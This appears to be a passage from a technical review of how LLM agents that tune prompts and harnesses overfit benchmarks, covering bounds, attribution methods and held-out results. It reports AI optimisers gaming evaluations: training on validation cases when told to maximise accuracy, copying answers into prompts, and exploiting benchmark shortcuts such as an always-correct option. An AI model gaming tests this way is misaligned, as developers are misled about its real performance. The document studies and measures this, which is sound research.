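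One reason for the good record is that ordinary researchers don't behave like the attackers in the proofs. Blum and Hardt note that people who check only whether a new model scores well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Feldman and colleagues add that effective attacks on benchmarks with many labels are sophisticated enough that a well-meaning practitioner is unlikely to carry one out by accident. A language model that runs hundreds of experiments could behave differently from both the researchers and the attackers.

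### Can a short prompt carry the result?

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. An agent called the explorer, Claude Opus running in Claude Code, repeatedly rewrote a program that trains a machine-learning model and received feedback from a validation set it could not open. The researchers measured real performance on a separate holdout set that the explorer never saw. They used eight datasets, covering tasks such as income prediction, film-review sentiment, image recognition and language modelling. Most of the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 cases.

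Their hypothesis was that successful strategies are short. A good training recipe may come out of hundreds of experiments, but an expert can often pass it on in a line of shorthand that names the type of model, the optimiser and a few settings. The counting argument explains why this matters. If a message can take only $|\mathcal M|$ possible values, and each message leads to one model without further reference to the validation set, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the validation score of every such model is within

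$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true performance. Few possible messages mean few chances to fit the validation set by luck.

To limit the explorer's output, a second agent read its full record and compressed the strategy into at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, received only this message and the training data, and built the model from scratch. The researchers compared the reproducer with the explorer at each of the explorer's 41 new best scores across the eight datasets. The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, 38 times with 32 tokens and 38 times with 64. The failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model. In one language-modelling run with about 30 special settings, the result could still be reproduced from 16 tokens but collapsed at 8.

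The 5% margin is lenient on some datasets. On film reviews, a reproducer with an empty prompt reached 91.1%, and the best model in a related experiment reached 94.3%, so even an empty prompt would have passed. The test is much harder to pass on gene expression, where the empty prompt gave 61.8% and the best model about 75%. The reproducer with an empty prompt did not match the explorer's later models on any of the six datasets where it was tried, so the short messages carried useful information.

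The other experiment limited the explorer's feedback after each evaluation to one bit, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This is stricter than Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which releases a rounded score. On all eight datasets, with three runs each, the explorer with one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded the one that saw full scores. The exact numbers evidently added little, perhaps because the changes that mattered were large enough for one bit to reveal them.

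One-bit feedback also gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models, whereas the output experiment covers only the reproducer's. For a limit of $T$ evaluations, the model at the $j$-th improvement depends only on which earlier evaluations were improvements. Because the first always counts as one, there are $N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possibilities, and the error is at most

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}},$$

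where $\delta_j$ is the share of the allowed failure probability for that improvement. Bertran and colleagues fixed the limits at 50 evaluations and seven improvements before starting. With 5,000 cases, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper inequality for accuracy scores cut the margins on the five classification datasets to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the gaps they measured between validation and holdout scores were all between 0 and 1.9 points.

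They then tried to make the explorer overfit. They told it that its sole objective was to maximise validation accuracy, let it open the validation cases, and on several datasets made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. The explorer began training on the validation cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, its validation score was more than 10% better than its holdout score. A reproducer with a 128-token summary failed to match the validation score at each of those 38 checkpoints, and also at 6 of the other 64. The method therefore reliably caught blatant overfitting, but the experiment included no subtle cases. It also does not separate the effects of the prompt and the access, because both changed together.

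### Why harness tuning may be different

The reassuring results depend on large validation sets. If the help desk gave its proposer one bit per evaluation under the same limits, 100 cases would leave a margin of about 17 points at the first improvement and 33 at the seventh. The bound for short messages is weaker. For a 32-token message with 100,000 possible tokens, it allows an error of about 20 points on 5,000 cases and guarantees nothing on 100. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, because it treats a random string of tokens as being as likely as a sensible recipe.

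Whether a short message can contain the whole answer key also depends on the size of the key. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry 16.6 bits, so 13 tokens could in principle encode all 200 bits of the help desk's labels. The harness would have to recognise each message and decode the labels, but a program could do both. For 50,000 yes/no cases, the key would take about 3,000 tokens, so it would not fit in a 32-token message.

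A proposer's text is often much longer than 32 tokens. SkillOpt's finished skill files can reach 2,000 tokens, and the household-task harness described earlier grew to 503 lines. In the compression experiments, the final model learned mostly from training data, between 20,000 and 1.28 million examples on most datasets, and the message only described how to use them. A harness has no such data, so anything the proposer adds to the agent's knowledge has to be in the text itself. A rule that fits one customer message therefore takes up as much space as a rule that holds for every customer.

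The feedback is usually more detailed too. A proposer that studies its search set sees individual cases, outputs and traces, which is closer to the conditions under which the explorer overfitted than to receiving a single bit per version. Melcer and colleagues found that such a proposer doesn't always memorise, but nothing in their tuner's method would have prevented it from copying the answers.

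## How much of the gain survives on tasks the optimiser never saw?

In several experiments from 2026, researchers tuned a harness on some tasks and then scored it on tasks not used for tuning. The gain on those tasks ranged from nothing to several points, and some tuned harnesses did worse than the ones they replaced.

### Tuning on half of a benchmark

Wang and colleagues split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. They tuned the agent with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), in which a model reads the agent's runs and rewrites its prompts, tools and memory. AHE normally also looks for harnesses that other people have built for the same benchmark, but the researchers switched this off so that any gain had to come from the feedback. They ran five rounds of tuning and averaged every result over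 two independent runs.

On the test tasks, the tuned harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 63.3% to 64.5%, left GPT-5.4 at 72.1% and lowered GPT-5.4 mini from 54.4% to 53.0%. The average change was zero. Ten rounds of tuning with Claude Opus 4.6 changed the score by −0.3 points. Each model made only 68 attempts (two runs on 34 tasks), so no model's score changed by more than about one attempt, and the test could easily have missed a real gain of a few points.

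Wang and colleagues interpret the result as severe overfitting, but AHE gained little even when they tuned and scored it on the same 89 tasks, where the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the tuning hardly worked than that it overfitted. They suggest that frontier models already solve most Terminal-Bench tasks with a command line and a short prompt, which leaves little for a better harness to fix. They found much larger gains on long games.

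They also examined the edits in a variant that tunes a separate harness for each task. Most edits stored a fix for that task. One was an instruction to install a specific version of a proof checker, and another added facts about a dataset to the prompt. Such notes save time, but a capable agent could rediscover most of this information within one attempt, and the notes seldom turned a failure into a success.

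### Tuning compared with extra attempts

Five rounds of tuning on 89 tasks take 445 agent runs. A developer could instead use those runs to attempt each task five times with the original harness. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the full benchmark, averaging over the three models.

| Use of five runs per task | Success without tests (%) | Solved in at least one of five attempts, with tests (%) |
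|---|---|---|
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness tuned for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separate harness tuned for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the model has to pick the best of its independent attempts. A single attempt with the original harness succeeds 68.2% of the time in this setting. With tests, every method can use the test results, and a task counts as solved if any attempt passes. The harness tuned for all tasks came last in both columns. When the researchers doubled the budget for Claude Opus 4.6, separate harnesses moved ahead of revised attempts, at 94.4% against 93.1%, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

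The results with tests apply where somebody can check the outcome, as in software repair. A help desk can't tell which of five replies to a new message is right, so the column without tests is the better guide there. The comparison also leaves out that five attempts make every future message five times as expensive, whereas the company pays for tuning once. A smaller gain from tuning could therefore be better value for a busy service, provided that it carries over to new messages.

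### Searching and reporting on the same tasks

Wang and colleagues criticise Meta-Harness, among other systems, for using the same benchmark for feedback and final results. Lee and colleagues had explained this choice when they introduced Meta-Harness. They searched and reported on all 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, the version before Wang and colleagues' benchmark. They treat the search as a "discovery problem", in which the aim is to find a harness that does well on a hard public benchmark. They add that other teams also tune repeatedly on TerminalBench, and that the benchmark is so small and expensive that splitting it would weaken the search signal. To check for overfitting, they read the tuned harnesses and searched them automatically for text specific to individual tasks.

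This defence works for a leaderboard where the competitors have also tuned on the tasks, but it doesn't show that the harness is better at other work. With Claude Opus 4.6, the tuned harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, against 74.7% for one of the hand-built harnesses the search started from, a difference of about one and a half tasks out of 89. A typical Meta-Harness run evaluates about 60 versions, and choosing the best of that many can produce a gain of this size by luck. A search for task-specific text would also miss a rule that exploits a pattern without naming any task, such as the one that always picks the same kind of option on LiveMath.

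Lee and colleagues did use separate test tasks in their other two experiments. They tuned a text-classification harness on three datasets and tested it on nine others, where it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-designed alternative. They also used 250 problems to tune a harness that retrieves solved mathematics problems as examples. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, it raised the average accuracy of five models by 4.7 points, although they had used only one of the five in the tuning. An ordinary keyword search for examples raised it by 3.4 points, so the tuning itself contributed about 1.3 points.

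### Splitting a gain into three parts

A test set can show how much of a gain carries over, but it doesn't explain why the score rose. *Harness-Delta Attribution*, the method of Ding and colleagues, divides the gain on the search set into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder that may be real improvement. Let $s_0$ be the starting harness's score on the search set and $s_1$ the tuned harness's score. The method builds two more harnesses for comparison. One is the starting harness with as much computation as the tuned one uses, which scores $s_c$. The other is the tuned harness with its detected shortcuts disabled, which scores $s_n$. The whole gain then splits into three parts:

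$$s_1 - s_0 = \underbrace{(s_c - s_0)}_{T} + \underbrace{(s_1 - s_n)}_{O} + \underbrace{(s_n - s_c)}_{G}.$$

$T$ is the gain from extra computation, $O$ is the gain from overfitting and $G$ is the remainder. The scores $s_c$ and $s_n$ cancel, so $T$, $O$ and $G$ always add up to the whole gain.

Suppose tuning raises the help-desk agent's score from 70% to 90%. The starting harness scores 74% when it makes as many model calls as the tuned one, and the tuned harness scores 80% without its list of memorised messages. Extra computation then accounts for 4 of the 20 points gained and overfitting for 10, which leaves 6.

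An AI agent does most of the analysis, and a person reviews it at two points. The agent matches computation by comparing the number of model calls or tokens. If the tuned harness makes ten times as many calls, the starting harness might run ten times on each task and either take a majority vote or pass the task if any run succeeds. The second rule may overstate $T$, since in live use nobody would know which run had succeeded. The agent looks for overfitting by searching the harness and its execution traces for fixed answers, look-up tables, thresholds fitted to the benchmark and similar shortcuts, then disables each one with the smallest possible change. Any shortcut it misses still raises $s_n$ and counts towards $G$, so Ding and colleagues treat $O$ as a lower bound on overfitting and $G$ as an upper bound on real improvement.

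They applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning system, covering 11 models and three systems (Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and AHE). In 21 combinations, the gain on the search set was statistically significant. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving 32%. The two together explained more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21. Average results differ widely between benchmarks.

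| Benchmark | Significant settings | Overfitting (%) | Extra computation (%) | Remainder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89 | 0 | 11 |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 90 |

Overfitting accounts for about 85% of the gain on ALFWorld and LiveMath and about 3% on the other two benchmarks, so the overall figure of 54% could be very different with another selection of benchmarks. The main shortcut on LiveMath was to pick the option that is right every time it appears. CREATE rewards large sets of good and varied answers, so a harness can gain by calling the model more often, and one tuned harness made 20 calls per question. With another model, the starting harness beat the tuned one when both used the same amount of computation.

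Deciding whether a shortcut is overfitting requires judgement. The ALFWorld controller that never calls the model has a table of likely places for 47 household objects and rules for cleaning, heating and cooling them. Ding and colleagues attribute its whole gain to overfitting because the rules depend on the simulator's wording and fixed patterns and may fail after small changes. A developer whose product only had to work in that simulator could reasonably call the gain an improvement.

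In software repair, one tuned harness warned the agent when its patch added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8, because successful patches in the search set tended to be short. The warning accounted for 23% of the harness's gain, but it could discourage valid longer repairs. The harness also alerted the agent when an edit changed no files, which should help in any project.

The remainder doesn't guarantee that a gain will transfer. Ding and colleagues also scored the tuned harnesses on test tasks. Outside ALFWorld, the test gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 settings and less than half the search gain in 8. In 4 settings, the tuned harness did worse than the starting one. Two of those were software-repair settings where the method had found no overfitting or extra computation. Their search gains were only 4 and 6 tasks out of 48, so luck in choosing the best version may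 explain much of them.

### Choosing versions on a validation set

The usual safeguard is to choose versions by their scores on cases the proposer hasn't studied. Ding and colleagues tested this with Meta-Harness in 16 settings. The proposer saw full results for the search tasks but only the aggregate score for a validation set. The researchers then compared the test-task results of the version with the best search score and the version with the best validation score.

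The version chosen by validation score did better on the test set in 10 settings and worse in 6. If the two selection methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to validation would occur about 23% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence. The size of the differences is more encouraging, as choosing by validation score raised the average test result by 8.0 points on ALFWorld, 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.8 on LiveMath, though it lowered the result slightly on CREATE.

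In 14 of the 16 settings, the version chosen by validation still gained less on the test tasks than the version with the best search score gained on the search tasks. This comparison makes the safeguard look worse than it is. Selection inflates the search gain, so even a perfect choice of version might not match it.

The validation sets were also small, with 18 questions for LiveMath and 24 tasks for software repair. If an agent solves half of all such tasks, its score on 24 of them has a standard error of about ten percentage points, so noise can easily hide the difference between two good versions. This noise probably caused some of the harm in the 6 unfavourable settings. Larger validation sets would reduce it, but they would not remove a flaw that the validation and search sets share.

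### Test sets with the same flaw

The option that is always right on LiveMath also appears in the test set. The harness tuned for the smallest model got every test question with that option right but only 31% of the others, so its overall test score was 60%. The 31% is the better prediction of accuracy on questions without that option, but a developer who saw only the overall score would think the harness had made the model much better at mathematics.

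A random split preserves such patterns because every part comes from the same source. The help desk could have this problem if its staff had copied the queue's name into the subject line of old messages. An agent that reads the subject line would do equally well on the search and test sets, but new messages from customers would not contain the queue's name. To detect this, the company would need to test on messages that staff had not yet handled.

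Ding and colleagues split ALFWorld more carefully. The search set had 50 games covering three kinds of task: moving an object, cleaning it and then moving it, and heating it and then moving it. Of the 120 test games, 95 had a new kind of task or took place in a bedroom, a room type absent from the search games. The controller that never calls a model still solved 93.3% of the test games.

They suggest that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, already knew the benchmark from its training. The controller's code supports this, because it includes a rule for cooling objects in the fridge although none of the search games required cooling anything. Common sense could also have supplied that rule, so it doesn't prove that the model remembered ALFWorld. In either case, the proposer used knowledge that no split of the benchmark could withhold. A test set can therefore show whether a harness works on more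 games of the same kind, but not whether the proposer could build a good one for tasks it has never encountered.

### A prompt that kept part of its gain

Tuning can produce a real gain even when the validation score exaggerates it. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, GEPA rewrote two prompts for an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A wrong answer scores zero. A correct one scores between 0 and 1 for the quality of its citations, judged mostly by LLMs. All questions based on the same article went into the same set, so no topic appeared in two sets. The search and validation sets had 24 questions each, and the test set had 500 questions on 254 topics.

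They repeated the tuning three times with different random seeds.

| Run | Gain on validation set | Gain on test set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 | 0.160 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 | 0.034 |

The mean test gain was 0.107, and the confidence interval excluded zero in every run. Reporting the first run's validation gain would have overstated the benefit by a factor of about 2.6. The difference between validation and test gains varied almost fivefold between runs, so one run gives little idea of how far a future validation gain will be above the test gain.

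Small validation sets can explain differences of this size. Scores vary so much between questions that the average of 24 has a standard error of about 0.06. The first run compared seven prompts. If all seven had been equally good and their errors independent, the best would have looked about 0.08 better than it was. The winning prompt in that run scored 0.093 higher on the validation set than on the test set. The starting prompt scored 0.030 lower on the validation set, which accounts for the rest of the difference between the validation and test gains.

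The proposer also copied answers into the prompts. In the first run's winning version, lists of training questions with their answers and sources made up 52% of the words in one prompt and 39% in the other. To see whether the lists helped, the researchers scored the tuned prompts on the same 24 training questions. The gain was 0.090, about the same as on unfamiliar topics, and the share of correct answers stayed at 92%. On new questions about the training topics, the gain was smaller for topics whose answers the prompt contained (0.071) than for the others (0.154).

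The copied answers could help only a little, because the starting agent already answered 92% of the training questions correctly and most of the remaining reward depended on citations. Several of the stored answers were also wrong. At the help desk, by contrast, the label is the whole answer and the first version gets 30% of messages wrong, so a stored list would raise the search score sharply. Because the questions were split by topic, answers to the training questions were useless on the validation questions and gave no advantage under the rule that chose the final prompt. The proposer wrote them anyway, and they survived because they came with useful edits.

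When the researchers deleted the copied answers, the remaining instructions kept 0.047 of the 0.083 gain on 100 test questions. The difference of 0.036 could be due to chance. The useful instructions were general, such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the page supports it. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's judges with Claude Opus 4.8 on 12 test questions, the gain was 0.129, compared with 0.069 under the original judges, so it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of those judges.

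Wahi's judge of code quality lost much more. After six rounds of tuning, it matched the reference ratings on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning but, by the earlier estimate, on only about 41% of the others. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this, even for the best of six attempts, because a judge with 41% accuracy would match at least 12 of 15 directories only about once in 400 trials. The tuned instructions probably fitted the 15 directories too closely, but the change in who supplied the ratings may also have contributed.

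### Transfer to other benchmarks

A stronger test is to tune a harness on one benchmark and score it on another. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *TransHarness*. They ran each agent three times on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and looked for tasks it solved in one run and failed in another. A model compared the two runs and wrote an intervention, which gives the agent advice when a particular condition arises during a run. For example, when an agent's tests pass, an intervention may prompt it to check whether they cover all the requirements.

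The system then checks how each intervention would have behaved in recorded pairs of runs from other tasks, each with one successful and one failed run. It rejects an intervention that would fire in both runs of at least 90% of the pairs, or that would fire in only the successful run more often than in only the failed one. Another check rejects advice that depends on the solution to the original task. The researchers froze the remaining interventions before testing.

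The evaluation covered three models, each in a simple and a more developed harness, on DeepSWE v1.1 (113 tasks) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks). All 12 combinations improved, by 1.1 to 7.9 points and by 3.5 on average. The combinations with the highest final score on each benchmark gained 3.2 and 5.6 points, with 95% confidence intervals of −2.4 to 8.8 and −1.1 to 12.4. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is conclusive alone. Gains in all 12 combinations are harder to attribute to chance, although the combinations are not independent because they share test tasks.

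Xia and colleagues also explain why strong agents are hard to improve. If the starting agent solves a share $p_0$ of the tasks, and the new harness rescues a share $r$ of its failures but spoils a share $q$ of its successes, the score changes by

$$\Delta = (1-p_0)\,r - p_0\,q.$$

An agent that starts at 73.2% can gain on about 27 of every 100 tasks and lose on about 73, so its score rises only if $q$ is less than about $0.37\,r$. The table shows how four tuning methods, all starting from the same harness and recorded runs, affected this agent on DeepSWE.

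| Method | Points from rescued failures | Points from spoiled successes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +12.7 | −16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | +13.3 | −13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | +11.5 | −11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | +13.0 | −9.7 | +3.2 |

Not all of the rescued failures are improvements. Agents can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another, so rerunning the unchanged harness would also rescue some failures and spoil about as many successes. The results for Self-Harness and RRSI look much like such a rerun. TransHarness rescued no more failures than Self-Harness but spoiled fewer successes.

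Meta-Harness gained 2.0 points on the 100 source tasks but lost 4.1 on DeepSWE. This supports Wang and colleagues' warning about judging a harness by the tasks used to optimise it. But Xia and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, with different search budgets, and none of RRSI's candidates had passed RRSI's acceptance rule. The comparison is therefore less reliable as evidence about the methods than about the risk that gains won't transfer.

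The number of source tasks also mattered. TransHarness lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 points when it learned from 25 tasks and by 2.4 points with 50, but raised it by 1.2 points with 75 and by 3.2 points with 100. The help-desk company has only 100 messages, so holding some out for validation and testing could leave so few that tuning lowers the score. Help-desk messages are much simpler than software repairs, however, so the number needed may be different.

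### Tuning on several benchmarks at once

Another way to discourage benchmark-specific tricks is to make one harness serve many kinds of task. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started with a 49-line harness and tuned it on five benchmarks for command-line work, software repair, office documents, banking support and general assistance. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 12 new tasks from each benchmark, then the same model read the results and rewrote the harness. The test tasks came from the same benchmarks but were not used for tuning.

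The average test score rose by 5.26 points with GLM-5.3 and by 4.95 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, and three separate tuning runs with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar scores. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.93 points, which could be chance. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 9.23. Luna had written code that deleted older parts of the conversation when it grew too long, often including the user's requests. The agent then took longer to finish, and Luna wrongly classified the longer runs as useless repetition and made the harness delete even more.

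Xu found large gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Wang and colleagues had found none. On 29 test tasks, GLM-5.3 rose from 50.6% to 63.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 66.7% to an average of 84.7%. Both experiments began with little more than a command-line tool, but they used different models and tuning systems, so it isn't certain why their results differ. Xu's starting harness had some basic faults. It set no time limit on commands and passed their full output to the model, so a single long output could end a run. For GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all of the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out.

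The harness tuned with GPT-5.6 Sol also gained an average of 12.47 points on five benchmarks that Xu had not used for tuning. Most of this came from BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness had crashed on 65 of that benchmark's tasks because of excessive output, and the tuned one solved 57 of those. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.58 points, which could be due to chance. Limiting the length of outputs is a real improvement that doesn't depend on the details of any benchmark, but it helps only where long outputs cause failures.

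Xu's method accepts any new version that stays within the limit on added code and runs without errors. It never compares the scores of the old and new versions, and each round uses new tasks. It therefore can't pick a version because of a lucky score, but it also has no way to reject a harmful edit. After two more rounds, mostly on a sixth benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's average on the original five fell by 2.69 points. A rule from the last edit had made one category of assistance task impossible, and the old tasks that Xu mixed in to catch such damage included none from that category.

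## How much must the optimiser see in order to improve anything?

A proposer that sees nothing about the cases can't memorise them, but it also has little to work with. If the help-desk company reveals only that the agent sorted 70 of 100 messages correctly, the proposer has no information about which 30 went wrong or why, so it has to guess at an edit and wait for the next score. Three teams have measured the effect of missing feedback by repeating the search with part of it withheld.

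### The cost of withholding traces

Lee and colleagues compared three levels of feedback to the proposer on text classification. The target agent received labelled examples one at a time, stored what it needed in memory and then classified new items, such as criminal cases by charge or symptoms by disease. The proposer always saw the code and scores of earlier harnesses. In one variant it also saw summaries written by a language model, and in the full system it could read the raw execution traces.

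| What the proposer saw | Median accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The median harness found with traces beat the best one from either restricted search. Summaries didn't help, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the summaries left out details the proposer needed for its diagnosis.

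These accuracies come from the search set, so the proposer with traces had studied the cases that produced its score. The harness that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6% on the test set, about eight points below the best search score but 7.7 points above the best hand-designed alternative, so the search found a real improvement. They give no test scores for the restricted searches, and some of the 15-point difference in the medians may come from memorising.

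*HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuner that improves prompts for writing database queries and Python functions, and reports results on held-out data. In each round, the proposer reads 32 programs that failed and 32 that succeeded, along with what happened when they ran. On BIRD-SQL, a benchmark of database questions, tuning raised test accuracy from 59.4% to 63.6%. When the researchers removed only the example programs, accuracy was 59.2%, no better than before tuning. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the full loop gained 4.7 points and the loop without examples gained slightly less than half as much.

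A few examples gave most of the benefit. With eight failures and eight successes per round, accuracy reached 62.4% on BIRD-SQL and 51.5% on BigCodeBench, compared with 63.6% and 52.6% with 32 of each. Using 64 of each brought no further gain. The successes also seem useful. Lu and colleagues found that accepted edits fixed an average of 2.10 wrong answers for each right answer they broke with both kinds of example, and 1.81 with failures alone, although on BigCodeBench failures alone did slightly better.

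In a third experiment, traces hardly mattered. In *MoMHa* (2026), Mukherjee and Tanjim tuned harnesses for accuracy, safety and low token use at the same time. Replacing the traces with plain scores lowered the overall result from 0.611 to 0.604 and the safety score from 0.781 to 0.754. One likely reason is that their proposer starts with a file of useful strategies and common failures for each kind of task, so it has less to learn from the traces.

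### Why the useful detail is also the risky detail

The log of Lee and colleagues' search on command-line tasks shows how a proposer uses traces. The starting harness solved 64.4% of the tasks, and the first two edits lowered this to 58.9% and 57.8%. Each edit repaired a different suspected bug, but both also added an instruction to clean up before finishing. The proposer concluded that this instruction had made the agent delete files it still needed. It removed the instruction, kept the repairs and got 63.3%. After more failed attempts to change how the agent finishes a task, it made the harness list the installed languages and available files before the agent's first step. This became the best version of the run.

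The scores alone would have shown the proposer only that two edits had failed. The code showed what the edits had in common, and the traces showed how that could do harm. The diagnosis may still be partly wrong, because a drop of five or six points on 89 tasks is about the size of the sampling error. A proposer with detailed feedback can also produce a convincing explanation for noise.

Suppose the trace for the help-desk message about a double charge and a failed login shows that the agent found the duplicate payment but gave more weight to the login problem, and so sent the message to account access. The proposer can now write that complaints about money go to billing first, or that this exact message goes to billing. Both edits depend on the same information, fix the case and raise the search score by one point. The company can't show the proposer why the agent failed on a message without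 also showing it the message.

### Choosing what to show

A company that has decided to share traces must still choose how many cases to include and how much of each. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026) studied both choices in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*. They tuned prompts for eight reasoning tasks, showing the optimiser one, three or five examples per update. On held-out questions, one example gave the best result on three tasks, three examples on another three, and five examples on the remaining two. Larger batches often helped early in the tuning and then stopped helping. They also had a model improve programs that play Atari games. Longer records of play gave better programs in four of the eight games, and feedback after each move gave better programs in the other four.

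In a larger experiment, a model rewrote the harness of a command-line agent after seeing 1, 5 or 35 tasks, with 10%, 50% or 100% of each trace. The best of 18 settings used five tasks and half of each trace, and solved 80% of the test tasks. Showing all 35 tasks in full, from the same starting harness, solved 47%. However, there were only 15 test tasks, and the 18 settings averaged 53%. If all the settings had been equally good and their errors independent, the best would have scored about 77% by luck. The sweep is therefore weak evidence about which setting to use.

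The two choices compete for space when the optimiser has a fixed context budget. Suppose the harness is $a$ tokens long, each task description $p$ tokens and each recorded step $s$ tokens. By Nie and colleagues' estimate, showing $L$ steps from each of $B$ tasks then uses about

$$a + B\,(p + sL)$$

tokens. They tested three combinations of $B$ and $L$ at each of five budgets on two benchmarks. The longest traces gave the best result in 2 of the 10 comparisons, and chance alone would give about 3.

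Their experiments on command-line tasks suggested showing about $\tfrac{2}{3}\,p/s$ steps per task, which came to 8 steps there. On a software-engineering benchmark with long task descriptions, the same formula gave 51 steps. The resulting harnesses scored on average 0.3 points below the best tested setting, while those built from the longest traces scored 2.9 points below it. That 2.6-point difference is only about one and a half of the 53 test tasks. The rule was less accurate when transferred from the software-engineering benchmark to the command-line tasks, where it missed the best setting by 3.8 points on average.

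These results are compatible with Lee and colleagues' because the two systems receive evidence differently. Nie and colleagues' optimiser rewrites the harness in one model call, with all the evidence in its context. Lee and colleagues' proposer is a coding agent that searches a folder of records, so it can ignore what it doesn't need. One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens of records, and the proposer opened a median of 82 files per round. A full record is therefore useful to a proposer that can search it, but one that must read everything at once may do better with a selection.

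### Two ways to divide the cases

Mukherjee and Tanjim use one set of 50 cases per domain for the whole search. Their proposer can read these cases, the score of each case and the traces. They select the harness using the same 50 cases, and the final result comes from another 50 that the proposer never sees.

This keeps the reported result valid, but it can lead to a poor choice of harness. A harness that stores the answers to the search cases would be selected and then fail the test. Luck can also affect the selection, since each domain has about 100 evaluations. If 100 equally good harnesses each had a 60% chance of solving each case, and their errors were independent, the best would score about 77% on 50 cases.

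HERO uses different cases for reading and for choosing. The proposer studies a diagnosis set, and an update set determines whether the system accepts an edit. Where there are enough cases, a third set picks the final prompt. The optimisation never touches the test set. For each case $x$ in the update set, the system compares the candidate prompt $h$ with the current prompt $h_t$:

$$d_h(x) = R(y_h, x) - R(y_t, x),$$

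where $R$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and $y_h$ and $y_t$ are the programs written with each prompt. The difference is therefore +1 for a fix, −1 for a new failure and 0 for no change. A candidate replaces the current prompt if the average difference exceeds 0.01. A memorised diagnosis case adds nothing to this average, so an edit that only memorises has no advantage.

The proposer in HERO sees reference information for the diagnosis cases, but the system rejects any edit containing specific values or identifiers that occur only in the reference solutions. On the Python benchmarks, it also hides error messages that contain expected outputs, so the proposer gets only a pass or fail and the type of error. When Lu and colleagues ran Meta-Harness for comparison, they set a stricter limit, making evaluation examples and reference labels inaccessible. Meta-Harness finished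 below the starting prompt on two of four benchmarks, but they had also changed its proposer model and given it only 4 to 11 rounds, so hiding the labels may not be the cause.

Both designs produced gains on cases the proposer had never seen. HERO's tuned prompts beat the starting prompts by 4.2 to 11.5 points on its four benchmarks. Mukherjee and Tanjim's harnesses averaged 53.9% on seven kinds of task, compared with 47.8% for a version of the search that aimed only at accuracy. Nobody has compared the two ways of dividing the cases on the same tasks, so the benefit of a separate update set has not been measured. HERO's acceptance rule is also fairly loose, because its first comparison uses only 50 cases and one net fix, worth about two points, is enough to pass. On three of the four benchmarks, HERO also uses the update set to choose the final prompt, so the set has to support two rounds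 of selection.

### What a hidden test set still lets through

Many systems compromise by showing the proposer everything about the search cases and nothing about the test cases. This keeps most of the benefit of traces and stops the proposer from copying test answers, but information about the test set can still influence the result in other ways.

Hidden test cases can still influence the optimisation through the developer's own monitoring. Wahi's tuning system keeps the test cases hidden but records the test pass rate after every round, and warns the developer if the training score rises while the test score doesn't. If the developer stops the loop or discards an edit because of this warning, the test set has become a validation set. In Wahi's largest run, the training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, which Wahi considers good evidence that the gain carries over.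 The held-out part had only 19 cases, so the rise amounts to two cases, and rerunning an unchanged evaluation could move a result by one.

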